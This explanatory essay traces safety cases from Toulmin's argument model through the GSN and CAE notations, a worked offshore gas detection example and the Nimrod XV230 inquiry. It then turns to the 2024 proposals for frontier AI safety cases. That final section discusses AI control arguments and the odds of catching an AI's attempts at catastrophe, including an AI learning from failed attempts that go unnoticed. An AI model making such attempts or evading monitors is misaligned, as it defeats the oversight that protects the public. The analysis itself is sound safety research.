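HSE expected offshore companies to argue clearly and convincingly but did not tell them how to lay out an argument. In the early 1990s, as the offshore regime was taking shape, engineers at the University of York and at Adelard, a London consultancy, were developing methods for doing so. York's method became Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Adelard's became Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). Both resemble a model of argument from a 1958 philosophy book.

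### Toulmin's model

In *The Uses of Argument*, the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin complained that formal logic is a poor guide to how people justify what they say in a court, a laboratory or an ordinary conversation. He divided an argument into six parts and illustrated them with a man called Harry:

- **Claim:** Harry is a British subject.
- **Data:** He was born in Bermuda.
- **Warrant:** People born in Bermuda are generally British subjects.
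- **Backing:** The nationality statutes provide for this.
- **Qualifier:** The claim holds "presumably".
- **Rebuttal:** It fails if both his parents were foreigners, or if he has since become an American.

People often leave the warrant unsaid. A birth certificate can settle whether Harry was born in Bermuda, but no amount of further proof of his birthplace will explain why being born there makes him British. Similarly, a test report records how equipment behaved in the test, and safety engineers need a further reason to think it will behave the same way in an accident.

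### York: arguments that readers could find

John McDermid's research group at York first tried to apply Toulmin's model directly to industrial safety cases, in a project called ASAM (A Safety Argument Manager). According to the University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, an account of the research and its impact, this did not work because the companies needed to present their reasoning at several levels of detail, for example from an overall claim about an aircraft down to a claim about one valve. The group therefore combined Toulmin's ideas with a technique from requirements engineering, in which designers break a broad goal into smaller ones. GSN came out of the successor project, ASAM-II.

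A British government research council paid for both projects. The industrial partners on ASAM-II were Rolls-Royce, British Aerospace, Lloyd's Register, the software company Logica and York Software Engineering. They tried out the notation in pilot projects.

*Safety Case Development*, a 1995 conference paper by Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, describes the problem the York group wanted to solve, drawing on their experience of the aerospace, car, nuclear and rail industries. Safety cases were becoming longer and more expensive as systems grew more complex and certification standards stricter. Engineers normally wrote them as one continuous document summarising the results in many other documents, and the detail could bury the main line of reasoning. When the researchers studied real cases, they always had to annotate and cross-reference them to find the argument, which was often convincing. Some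 of the design assumptions were not in the document at all, and only a few key people on the project knew them.

Wilson and colleagues thought that most of these safety cases were good, since in their experience skilled engineers normally produced sound ones. Unclear reasoning might hide a flaw, or introduce one when somebody later changed the system, but they presented the difficulties mainly as a matter of cost. GSN thus began as a way to make arguments easier to follow and cheaper to maintain.

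The York researchers also assumed that the law or a standard already required companies to produce a safety case, and offered them a better way to write it. The first step in their method was to write down the customer's and the regulator's safety requirements as top-level goals. Kelly and McDermid were more explicit in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, where they quoted the railway regulations of 1994, which obliged a company to revise its safety case whenever appropriate. They pointed out that such rules offered little advice on how to do so, and proposed GSN as the means. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, likewise began with a shift in European regulation from prescriptive codes to requiring developers and operators to argue that their systems were acceptably safe.

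The early papers had no settled definition of the notation, and the first companies to use it did so inconsistently. Tim Kelly's doctoral thesis, *Arguing Safety* (1998; numbered as a 1999 York computer science report), fixed the meaning of the symbols and gave a step-by-step method for building an argument.

According to the University of York, the early users of GSN were mainly in air traffic management, military aerospace and defence. By 2013 Adelard was reporting that 75% of British military aircraft had a safety case based on GSN. York lists offshore oil and gas among the industries that adopted the notation later. Its example dates from 2009, sixteen years after the offshore safety case regulations came into force.

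### Adelard: design faults and nuclear money

Adelard's engineers came to the subject through software and nuclear power. In *Safety and Assurance Cases*, Bloomfield and Bishop (2010) trace their ideas to the public inquiry into Sizewell B, Britain's first pressurised water reactor, and in particular to its emergency shutdown system. Habli and his co-authors describe York and Adelard as both building on Toulmin, but Bloomfield and Bishop say their work was similar to Toulmin's and developed "somewhat independently".

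They first set out the approach in SHIP (Safety of Hazardous Industrial Processes in the presence of design faults), a project that ran from 1993 to 1995 with partners in Britain, France, Italy and Finland. The European Commission's environment programme funded it, and the Centre for Software Reliability's *SHIP* page lists its total value as 600,000 ECU, the unit of account that preceded the euro.

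SHIP dealt with design faults, a different problem from York's. A pump can wear out, but software does not, so it fails only because someone designed or wrote it wrongly. Complex plants contain design faults too, and SHIP's engineers hoped that methods for dealing with software faults would also work for whole plants. Most software standards of the time told developers what process to follow but gave no estimate of how reliable the finished product would be. The Adelard engineers wanted an argument that could produce that estimate.

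Bishop and Bloomfield (1995) wrote in *The SHIP Safety Case Approach* that the concept of a safety case "grew out of work in the nuclear industry". They saw themselves as formalising the concept and extending it to software. Like the York group, they cited existing law as a reason such documents were already familiar, in their case the CIMAH regulations for chemical plants.

Bishop and Bloomfield then tried their structure on a safety case that others had written for the steel vessel that holds a reactor's core. A crack in the steel might grow with age, but periodic inspections should find it. If it grew right through the wall, the vessel would leak before it broke, and leak detectors would trigger a shutdown. Either protection should be enough by itself. A separate line of argument relied on the good record of similar vessels. Bishop and Bloomfield found that the whole case fitted their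 structure. The nuclear engineers had therefore built a layered argument, with more than one independent line of support, before either notation was available to them, and CAE made that structure easier to see.

Nuclear companies helped pay for the next stage. *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1998) acknowledges funding from the British nuclear industry's safety research programme, with contributions from British Nuclear Fuels, Nuclear Electric, Scottish Nuclear and Magnox Electric. These companies had to produce safety cases under their own site licences.

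Adelard published its safety case development manual in 1998. The manual drew a good deal on the nuclear research programme, including an analysis of how pressure vessel cases were built, but its detailed advice concerned computer systems for command, control and protection in any industry. It used the same definition of a safety case as the 1995 paper: a "documented body of evidence" that argues, validly and convincingly, for the system being safe enough in its particular use and surroundings. This definition treats the safety case as evidence that provides an argument, whereas the defence definition that Buhl and colleagues later adopted for AI treats it as an argument supported by evidence.

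The legal regimes and the notations therefore do not have entirely separate origins. Engineers who had worked on nuclear safety cases helped develop CAE, and nuclear operators helped fund it. The York group had looser connections to the nuclear industry. It presented early work on goal structuring at a 1995 conference on nuclear instrumentation. Kelly and McDermid's paper on maintenance, which Rolls-Royce funded, used a computer that shuts down a reactor as its extended example, apparently borrowing the details from Adelard's manual.

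### How to read a GSN diagram

The current definition of the notation is SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021). SCSC is the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British body for people who work in system safety, and the contributors to its standard include York, Adelard and the Ministry of Defence. A GSN diagram, which the standard calls a goal structure, usually has the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. It uses these symbols:

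| GSN element | Drawn as | What the author puts in it | Nearest equivalent in CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | One claim, as a full sentence | Claim |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | A short description of how the goals below support the goal above | Argument |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence, as a noun phrase | Evidence |
| Context | Rounded box | Information that defines or limits a claim or strategy | Usually part of the text |
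| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported | Usually part of the text |
| Justification | Oval marked J | A reason for making a claim or choosing a strategy | Usually part of the text |
| Undeveloped goal | Rectangle with a hollow diamond below | A claim that the author has not yet supported | A claim with nothing beneath it |

Two kinds of arrow connect the symbols. **SupportedBy**, with a solid head, runs from a claim to whatever supports it. A goal can point to other goals, to a strategy or directly to a solution, while a strategy can point only to goals. **InContextOf**, with a hollow head, runs from a goal or strategy to a context, assumption or justification. The arrows must never form a loop, because a claim would then support itself.

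A context or assumption applies to everything beneath the point where the author attaches it. If the top goal has the context "normal operation", the claims below it need not repeat the phrase but must not contradict it. A justification applies only to the goal or strategy beside it.

An author who draws two goals beneath a third asserts that if both lower claims are true, they are sufficient to establish the upper one. Adding a strategy between them explains the step but does not change the assertion. The basic notation has no symbol for Toulmin's "presumably" or for his rebuttal. Version 3 partly addresses this with two optional extensions. One lets a reviewer draw challenges to a claim, and the other lets the author attach a separate argument about how much confidence a particular link deserves.

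SCSC acknowledges that documenting an argument in GSN "does not establish the truth of that argument". It says the benefit is that engineers, assessors and certification authorities will understand the case better and so discuss it better.

### CAE and how it differs

CAE has three main parts. A claim is a statement about the system, evidence is material relevant to the claim, and an argument explains how the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, supports the claim. In the SHIP paper, the argument could be a proof, a calculation from failure rates, or a judgement that the design follows good standards, and one safety case might well need all three.

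The two notations overlap so much that Adelard sells a single program for drawing both, and most of its users draw GSN. The main difference is how much of the reasoning the author puts into symbols. A GSN author puts an assumption in its own oval, where a reader can see it at a glance, while a CAE author is more likely to explain it in a paragraph, which has room for the reasons but is easier to skip. Bloomfield and Bishop argue that context and assumptions are often too rich to fit in boxes, and that a purely graphical version would be simplistic and long-winded.

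GSN and CAE also treat evidence differently. In GSN, a goal may link directly to a solution, and the basic rules do not allow a strategy in between. CAE authors are supposed to put an argument between a claim and its evidence. Feakins and colleagues faulted a CAE diagram for resting a claim directly on evidence, which GSN would have allowed.

More recent work on CAE gives authors five standard kinds of argument to choose from, as Stroud (2026), in *Assurance Cases*, explains in a presentation for Adelard. An author can:

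- split a claim into parts
- make a vague claim precise
- replace a claim about one thing with a claim about something equivalent
- calculate or prove a value
- show that an item of evidence supports a claim directly.

The nuclear connection has also continued. Stroud lists guidance on the method that a nuclear industry forum issued in August 2024.

### A gas detection system in full

In an invented example, detectors around a compressor module on an offshore platform measure the gas in the air. When they detect enough gas, a controller closes valves that cut off the supply. Each release big enough to need this is a **demand** on the system.

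Demands arise 0.5 times a year, or once every two years. The system fails on 1 demand in 1,000. When it fails, the gas ignites 1 time in 10. The expected number of ignited releases a year is therefore

0.5 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.00005,

or one in 20,000 years. The company has set itself a target of no more than 0.0001 a year, or one in 10,000 years, so the system meets the target with a factor of two to spare. Without the system, the figure would be 0.05, or one ignited release every 20 years. Nearly everything depends on the claim that the system works 999 times out of 1,000.

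In GSN, the engineers could set out the argument like this, with labels of the kind that they would write in the symbols:

- **G1 (goal):** Gas releases in the compressor module ignite no more than 0.0001 times a year.
  - **C1 (context):** Description of the module and its operating limits.
  - **J1 (justification):** The company's safety policy sets this limit for ignited releases.
- **S1 (strategy, supporting G1):** Argument by multiplying the frequency of demands by the chances of failure and ignition.
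  - **A1 (assumption):** A release that the system shuts off does not ignite.
  - **A2 (assumption):** A fault that stops the system working does not make ignition more likely.
- **G2 (goal, under S1):** Demands arise 0.5 times a year.
  - **Sn1 (solution):** Log of gas releases, which records 10 in 20 years.
- **G3 (goal, under S1):** The system fails on 1 demand in 1,000.
  - **Sn2 (solution):** Test records, which show 2 failures in 2,000 tests.
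- **G4 (goal, under S1):** A release that the system fails to stop ignites 1 time in 10.
  - **Sn3 (solution):** Ignition study, based on the wind, the layout and the electrical equipment.
- **G5 (undeveloped goal, under S1):** Maintenance will keep the system as reliable as it was in the tests.

The engineers leave G5 undeveloped because the company has not yet written its maintenance plan. The hollow diamond marks the argument as unfinished. Once the plan exists, they can cite it as a fourth solution and remove the diamond.

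A CAE version would contain the same claims and evidence. It might start with the vaguer claim that the module is adequately safe from gas fires, then make it precise as the numerical target. A calculation would come next, with A1 and A2 written into its text. Below that, the author would have to explain how the log, the test records and the study each support a number.

Now suppose that G3 is false. The technicians tested each detector by holding a cup of gas over the sensor. This showed that the sensor, the controller and the valves worked. It did not show that gas from a real leak would reach the sensor. If the wind carries the gas past the detectors in 1 release in 50, the system fails on about 21 demands in 1,000, and the sum becomes

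0.5 × 0.021 × 0.1 ≈ 0.001.

That is about one ignited release in 1,000 years, ten times the target.

The diagram would look the same. Every goal is a proper sentence, every solution is a noun phrase, the arrows run between permitted symbols, and there are no loops. The arithmetic is correct, and the test records are genuine, with 2 failures in 2,000 tests. The mistake is in the arrow from G3 to Sn2, which represents the claim that these records are enough to establish how the system behaves on real demands.

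In the international standard on assurance cases, which Stroud quotes, an argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and *sound* only if its premises are also true. The argument here is unsound, although its calculation is valid. GSN's rules of grammar don't test for either property, so an engineer could follow them and still draw a diagram in which the goals don't together imply the claim above them.

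The error would probably not show up in the platform's own history either. Even if the system failed on 21 demands in 1,000, it would have had about a four-in-five chance of working in all ten releases in the log.

The argument lacks what Toulmin called a warrant, which here would be a reason to believe that a sensor that responds to a cup of gas will also respond to a leak. A CAE author who had to write that reason down might notice the problem. A GSN author could write it down too, by adding a goal such as "The tests reproduce the conditions of a real release" or by using the extension for confidence arguments, but the basic notation does not require it. An author using either notation could still write the reason down and wrongly believe it.

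The assumptions need the same care. If gas can ignite in the seconds before the valves close, A1 is false. Even if this happened in only 1 in 1,000 successful shutdowns, it alone would add about 0.0005 ignited releases a year, five times the target. GSN makes A1 visible, so a reviewer has a good chance of questioning it. But because A1 is an assumption, GSN also allows the author to leave it unsupported.

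A diagram is most useful when someone has found a mistake in the argument or its evidence. In Kelly and McDermid's method, an engineer puts a cross through the challenged item and follows the arrows back up. Here the cross on Sn2 spreads to G3, S1 and then G1, showing that the main safety claim has lost its support. In prose, the same number might appear in several chapters, and a hurried editor could miss some of the places that need correcting.

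In Kelly and McDermid's reactor example, the shutdown computer had to respond within 5 seconds. An analysis of its code gave a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and tests gave 2.4. When engineers discovered a flaw in the tool that had produced the analysis, the tests still supported the claim, with time to spare, while they repeated the analysis. Kelly and McDermid recommend having both diverse evidence and a margin, which they compare to a car's crumple zone. The gas system has only one source of evidence for G3. Its margin would absorb a failure rate of up to 1 in 500, but the true rate is about ten times that.

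All this depends on somebody noticing that there is something to mark with a cross, which Kelly and McDermid admit can be extremely difficult. In their example, train drivers may learn to cancel a warning buzzer in the cab without thinking if it sounds too often, while the safety case still depends on the assumption that they respond to it.

### What the diagram leaves out

Suppose the platform is in British waters and the company includes the diagram in its safety case. If an inspector asks how the technicians tested the detectors and finds the answer unsatisfactory, HSE can withhold acceptance, and the platform cannot operate. Meeting the company's own target would not be enough, because the inspector could also ask why the company had not installed more detectors. If the mistake is discovered only after acceptance, HSE can still order a revision and, if the revision is inadequate, stop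 the platform from operating.

Suppose a company in an industry without such a law draws the same diagram. Its safety manager might spot the problem with G3 and write a memo about it. The directors could read the memo, decide the tests were good enough, and start the compressor.

Both companies have used GSN correctly. SCSC leaves it to the reader to decide whether the argument adequately supports the top goal, and recommends that people review the argument critically while they write, approve and maintain it. But using GSN does not determine who the reader is, or oblige the author to wait for the reader's decision. The 1995 version came slightly closer, because Wilson and colleagues treated a goal as a requirement that somebody "owned" and told engineers to record the owner. A regulator could therefore be named in the case as the owner of a top-level goal, though this gave it no power to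 stop the compressor. In the current standard a goal is a claim, and the basic symbols do not include an owner.

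## Defence standards and the Nimrod safety case

The Ministry of Defence (MoD) buys aircraft, ships and weapons, and it can write safety requirements into its contracts. In April 1991 it issued two interim standards for this purpose, Defence Standard 00-55 on software and Defence Standard 00-56 on hazards. A later issue of 00-56 contains the definition of a safety case that Buhl and colleagues used for AI.

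### From hazard logs to structured arguments

Software was the reason for both standards. Engineers could often judge a simple mechanical system by examining it, but faults in a program are much harder to see. The first 00-55, the Ministry of Defence's *Procurement of Safety Critical Software in Defence Equipment* (1991), covered only safety-critical software, not the safety of the whole system. As Bradley (1993) notes in *Requirements for Defence Standard 00–55*, the standard made formal methods compulsory. These are mathematical techniques for specifying a program and proving that the code meets the specification.

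A project therefore had to know which of its software was critical, and 00-56 set out how to decide. Geary (1991), in *Safety Management*, explained the reasoning from inside the MoD. Contractors would analyse hazards from early in the design and record them in a **hazard log**, which would be central to the evidence a safety assessor needed. Geary already used the term "safety case", but the main record was a list of hazards and what people had done about them, and no overall argument was required.

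Geary also described how project safety committees often started work after the main design decisions. They then tended to assume that the design was tolerably safe, and spent their time producing papers and collecting approvals. The MoD wanted to end this practice, but the Nimrod inquiry found much the same thing eighteen years later.

The second issue of the Ministry of Defence's 00-56, retitled *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (1996), had a wider scope than the first. The second issue of 00-55, *Requirements for Safety Related Software in Defence Equipment* (1997), required a "software safety case" that gave a reasoned justification based on objective evidence. Contractors therefore had to argue that their software was safe some years before the standards defined a safety case for a whole system as a structured argument.

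With Issue 3 of 00-56, dated 17 December 2004, the MoD stopped mandating specific processes and instead required suppliers to justify their systems through safety cases containing explicit arguments, as Hamilton explains in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*. This gave more freedom to suppliers who used off-the-shelf products, since the way a finished product was developed can't be changed. The MoD declared 00-55 obsolete in April 2005, expecting 00-56 to cover software as well. According to *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (2014), repeated attempts to provide the necessary guidance fell short, people kept downloading the old standard, and the MoD decided to bring it back. Suppliers apparently still wanted to know which methods the MoD would accept.

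The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (Issue 4, 2007) defines the safety case in clause 9.1. The safety case "shall consist of a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", and must make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". The glossary has the same definition but ends it with "operating environment".

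The wording probably dates from Issue 3. The revision note to Issue 4 lists only updates for clarity and the removal of the "interim" label, and Hamilton's description of Issue 3 already refers to arguments and compelling evidence. The drafters may well have adapted Adelard's similar 1995 definition.

Software engineers at York and defence researchers in Australia repeated the definition, and the MoD's guidance for buyers, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), still quotes it.

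None of this made a notation compulsory. The requirements in Issue 4 do not mention GSN or CAE, and leave the contractor to agree the format of its safety documents with the Ministry of Defence (MoD). *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2007), which is MoD guidance, lists GSN diagrams among the items that the appendices "may include".

Some project teams used GSN anyway. The Ministry of Defence's *Tornado Safety Case* (2004) covers a combat aircraft that the Royal Air Force (RAF) had flown for many years. It is a GSN diagram, with an annex explaining the symbols. In another annex, the Ministry of Defence's *Tornado MAR Safety Case* (2004), the team tried to write down the "implicit safety case" that it deemed to have existed on 29 April 2003. This may have been a sensible way to document an old aircraft, but it assumes that a good argument already exists, and one purpose of writing the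 argument down is to find out whether it does.

### Contracts, military rules and licences

A defence contractor has to follow 00-56 because its contract requires it. Under Issue 4, the contractor and the MoD could agree to drop or replace a requirement, provided this did not make the system less safe or weaken the evidence for its safety. A nuclear operator cannot bargain over its licence conditions, and breaking one is a crime. A contractor that delivers a poor safety case has broken its contract, and the standard leaves most disputes to the contract's terms. Both parties must still obey general health and safety law, and following the standard does not protect them from prosecution.

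In the nuclear and offshore industries, the duty holder is normally the company, which must satisfy a regulator. Issue 4 instead defines the duty holder as a person in the MoD, and the contractor writes the safety case on that person's behalf. The MoD, as the customer, therefore owns the safety case that it has to judge.

The two sides accept a risk by agreeing that there is enough evidence. If they cannot agree, they should negotiate, with an independent arbitrator acceptable to both. HSE, by contrast, can refuse to accept an offshore safety case. The MoD could appoint an independent safety auditor for a project, but Issue 4 left this to the MoD's "sole discretion".

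Even ALARP has a different meaning in defence. Under Issue 4, the cost of a safety measure includes any loss of defence capability, so when the MoD assesses a modification, it can count the months a fleet would be grounded as well as the price.

Regulations introduced in September 2002 also made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft. They bound the MoD's own staff as well as its suppliers, but the department still oversaw its own compliance.

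The current version of 00-56, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), is still written for use in contracts. Its main change was to replace every "should" in the requirements with "shall", to avoid "commercial ambiguity". MoD staff can tailor its requirements to the contract, and only the accountable person in the MoD can decide that a risk is ALARP and tolerable.

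### How the Nimrod safety case was made

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Helmand Province in Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009. Parallel Project Training reprints the review's executive summary in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

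The most likely cause of the fire was that fuel overflowed during refuelling and touched a hot-air duct in a compartment next to a fuel tank. The aircraft's manufacturers created the danger in stages. They fitted the duct in about 1969, extended it in about 1979, and added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. The crew could not reach the compartment, which had no automatic fire suppression.

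The safety case should have found this. It took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the Review, as quoted in the London Review of Books piece *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's manufacturers, carried out the first two phases, the MoD's Nimrod project team carried out the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. All but the last few months of this work came before Issue 3 of 00-56, so even if that issue contained the "structured argument" definition, most of the work cannot have followed it.

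BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot-air duct, was both. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the job properly. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open, many with only a vague recommendation for further work.

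The project team and QinetiQ should have noticed this but did not. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge without adequate supervision, and it did not read BAE Systems' reports carefully. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the crucial meeting and later signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The project team then had to decide what to do about the remaining hazards, and it classed H73 as "tolerable".

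*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a later speech by Haddon-Cave (2017), described the safety case as "entirely outsourced" to the manufacturers and dated the outsourcing to 2004–05. According to the Review's more exact summary, the contractor failed to assess the fatal hazard, but MoD staff made the final misjudgement about it. Army Technology reported that Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the project team, told the inquest that the hazard assessment contained mistakes and called the layout a "fundamental design flaw".

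In November 2004, four months before the safety case was finished, a section of the same type of duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. This was one more chance to catch the mistake, and Haddon-Cave thought it should have been a "wake up call".

Haddon-Cave blamed the failure partly on a general assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This assumption reduced the safety case to filling in forms. The flying record was weak evidence about the risk of refuelling an ageing, busy aircraft in the air. The fleet had flown without the permanent refuelling equipment for about the first 20 years, and the RAF used the aircraft more heavily from the late 1990s. Fuel had also leaked in the 1970s and 1980s, and people had come to regard the leaks as normal.

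Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. He also identified other causes. The MoD's logistics organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years, and he found that the upheaval had distracted people from airworthiness. XV230 would probably have left service before 2006 if its replacement had arrived on time.

### What a diagram could have exposed

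Some of these failures were in the reasoning about the aircraft, and others were in how people checked that reasoning. The table gives a judgement on whether GSN or CAE could have helped with each.

| What went wrong | Type of failure | Could a notation have exposed it? |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems left H73 open and unclassified | Argument | Yes, if the diagram had a separate claim for each serious hazard |
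| People relied on 30 years of flying | Argument | Yes, if an author had written the assumption down |
| The project team classed H73 as tolerable | Argument | Partly: a reader could see what the rating rested on, but would still have to judge it |
| BAE Systems hid how much work remained | Oversight | Only if BAE Systems had drawn the gaps honestly |
| QinetiQ and the project team approved work without reading it properly | Oversight | No |
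| The project team did not properly appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the case | Oversight | No |
| Air and ground crews at the Nimrod's base took no part | Both | No, because a diagram can contain only what its authors know |

A notation could have helped most with hazard H73. In GSN, a hollow diamond under the claim that the duct was safe would have shown that the claim was undeveloped. Readers might miss an open hazard in hundreds of pages, but a diagram with diamonds under 40% of its hazards would look unfinished even to someone half listening to a presentation.

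This assumes that the author draws every hazard. In his speech, Haddon-Cave cites Kelly's warning about a GSN diagram that supports the claim "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" with a reference to the hazard log. Such a diagram could be complete under the notation's rules while H73 was still open in the log. The author would have replaced dozens of arguments with one claim and one reference. The reader would then have to check the log, and on the Nimrod the people responsible for checking did not read the reports they already had.

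Haddon-Cave listed a dozen faults in military safety cases generally. One was that outside consultants produced paperwork in back offices, including "outsized" GSN charts, for aircraft they might never have seen. He had seen GSN drawings that were yards long. He also warned that GSN can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because its top goal is that the system is safe, and people may then fit their reasoning to that conclusion.

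In making that point he mistook GSN for a type of fault-tree analysis. A fault tree works down from an accident or failure to the events that could cause it, while a goal structure works down from a claim to its support. His warning is still valid, and the mistake may even suggest a remedy, which is to ask how the aircraft could catch fire. To answer that, engineers have to look for leaks and hot pipes. If they ask why the aircraft is safe, they may stop once they have found enough reassuring evidence.

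Most of Haddon-Cave's other criticisms apply to prose as much as to diagrams. He complained that safety cases were very long, used obscure language and gave trivial hazards the same attention as catastrophic ones. Some safety cases for old aircraft were "archaeological exercises" in decades-old design documents, and they described the aircraft as designed while ignoring how it had aged. Auditors tended to check the process rather than the substance.

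A statutory regulator with the power to refuse the safety case might well have asked for a list of open hazards, and BAE Systems would have had a strong reason to close them first. But a regulator still has to read a safety case critically, and Haddon-Cave found some of the same faults on the railways, where the law required companies to have their safety cases accepted. Lord Cullen had heard evidence of these faults in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999. One witness complained that auditors chased "paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground, and that they seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

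### Risk cases and the defence of the idea

Haddon-Cave wanted the MoD to keep safety cases but change them. He recommended bringing them in-house and renaming them "risk cases", to remind people that they were about managing risk. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft would have a major role. Each type of aircraft would have one short risk case for its whole life, backed by a single register of risks. He also recommended an independent authority for military airworthiness.

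Haddon-Cave departed from the offshore model on who should own the case. Cullen had made the operator responsible for the safety case and the regulator responsible for judging it. Haddon-Cave wanted the regulator to own the risk case, and the regulator or the armed services to write it. That would have ended the outsourcing of the work, but a regulator that owns a case is less well placed to reject it.

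He also recommended replacing the definition in 00-56 with "A Risk Case is reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP", which would have dropped the words "argument" and "evidence". When he quoted the old definition in his speech, he wrote "comprehensive" where the standard has "comprehensible". The slip is a little unfair to the standard, because one of his main complaints was that safety cases were too long, and the drafters had asked for a case that people could understand.

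In December 2009, the Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, told MPs how the government was carrying out the recommendations, including the creation of a military aviation authority (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009). The authority's manual on aircraft safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, keeps the old name, "safety case", and includes an example of a structured argument built from claims, arguments and evidence. The MoD later set up a Defence Safety Authority to regulate safety across the armed forces. It is meant to be independent, but the Defence Secretary grants its powers by charter, so it is still less independent than ONR or HSE.

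The MoD reformed its oversight but kept its 2007 definition of a safety case, which Haddon-Cave's inquiry, the best known into a failed safety case, had advised it to replace. Buhl and colleagues adopted the same wording for AI. The inquiry's advice does not make the definition a bad one. It at least requires a sound argument and adequate evidence, and the Nimrod safety case failed because it lacked both.

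Supporters of safety cases reply that the Nimrod was a failure of practice. Haddon-Cave also called safety cases "invaluable" when used properly. In his response to Leveson, Wilkinson objected that she gave far more space to the Nimrod than to researchers who took a different view. He called the Nimrod a failure of "what was called a safety case regime" and did not think her paper had shown that safety cases do not work.

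His wording is apt because the Nimrod case had the name and paperwork of a safety case, but no outside regulator had to accept it. It is therefore weak evidence against the offshore regime, where a regulator must accept the safety case. It is stronger evidence against the belief that producing a safety case makes people think critically about safety, because BAE Systems, QinetiQ and the project team spent four years on one without doing so.

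The supporters' reply also has a weakness, because if they credit safety cases with every good outcome and blame every bad one only on the people who wrote them, no accident could count against the idea. Supporters need evidence that well-made safety cases are reasonably common and that they reduce accidents. Sujan and colleagues (2016) report both the claimed benefits and the criticism that there was little evidence that safety cases were effective as a tool for regulators. Habli and his co-authors, who work on safety cases themselves, acknowledge that supporters have mostly relied on theories such as Toulmin's and on plausible, common-sense arguments.

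## The 2024 papers that proposed safety cases for frontier AI

In March 2024, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues published *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, a long report on the arguments an AI developer could make. In October, Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published a paper on how companies and governments could use such arguments to make decisions. Both papers introduce safety cases as an established practice in other industries, but each covers several decades of nuclear, offshore, defence and software history in only a few sentences.

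### What a developer would argue

Clymer and colleagues define a safety case as a rationale that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe if the developer deploys it in a specific setting for a specific period. The estimated probability of a catastrophe has to be below an acceptable threshold (their example is 0.1%). The developer writes the case, and an "evaluator", such as a regulator or an industry committee, assesses it and decides whether to approve the deployment.

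They sort the possible arguments into four kinds, and illustrate them with a robber who might steal a diamond:

- **Inability:** the AI could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. (The robber is an infant.)
- **Control:** the AI might be able to, but the developer's restrictions prevent it. (The robber is in jail.)
- **Trustworthiness:** the AI is able to, but reliably behaves as intended. (The robber does not steal.)
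- **Deference:** a credible AI adviser judges that the AI is safe. (The head of the security service vouches for the diamond.)

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down this list as AI became more powerful. To argue inability, a developer has a red team, meaning people who play the attacker, list ways an AI could cause a catastrophe and devise harmless tasks that the AI would have to manage along the way. The developer then trains the AI on human demonstrations of those tasks, in case it has abilities that ordinary testing misses. If it still fails, it is probably too weak to be dangerous. Clymer and colleagues thought this argument could be strong for the models of early 2024 but would not last, because an AI able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities.

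Control arguments need some arithmetic. Suppose a developer runs a million copies of a model, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. If the copies were independent, the chance that at least one of them would do so is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

Clymer and colleagues reject this model, partly because a developer that caught one copy trying would react. They consider a strict policy under which the developer withdraws all its AI systems after catching a competent attempt, and waits for a new approval of its safety case. An attempt that fails unnoticed changes nothing, so the question is whether the AI succeeds before the developer catches it. The chance that it does is

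P(succeeds) / [P(succeeds) + P(caught)].

In an invented example, 1% of attempts succeed, the developer catches 49%, and the rest fail unnoticed. Once attempts begin, the chance of a catastrophe is 0.01 / 0.50, or 2%. If there is a 5% chance that the AI makes any competent attempt, the overall risk is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, which equals the example threshold of 0.1%. Clymer and colleagues warn that the attempts are not independent, because an AI could learn from its unnoticed failures. They suggest giving the AI some practice attempts before measuring how often it succeeds.

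The 2% figure also depends on the developer keeping its promise to withdraw everything. An offshore operator that ignores the safety procedures in its accepted safety case may be committing a crime, but the calculation does not oblige an AI company to keep its promise, however good its estimates are.

Clymer and colleagues recommend GSN for setting out the whole argument. Developers could also assign a probability to each claim and combine these probabilities in a Bayesian network, a diagram of how they depend on one another. As a precedent, they mention safety cases for NASA spacecraft and cite Morris and Beling (2001), but that paper's title, *Space shuttle RTOS bayesian network*, refers to one piece of software, a real-time operating system.

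### How a company or a regulator would use the case

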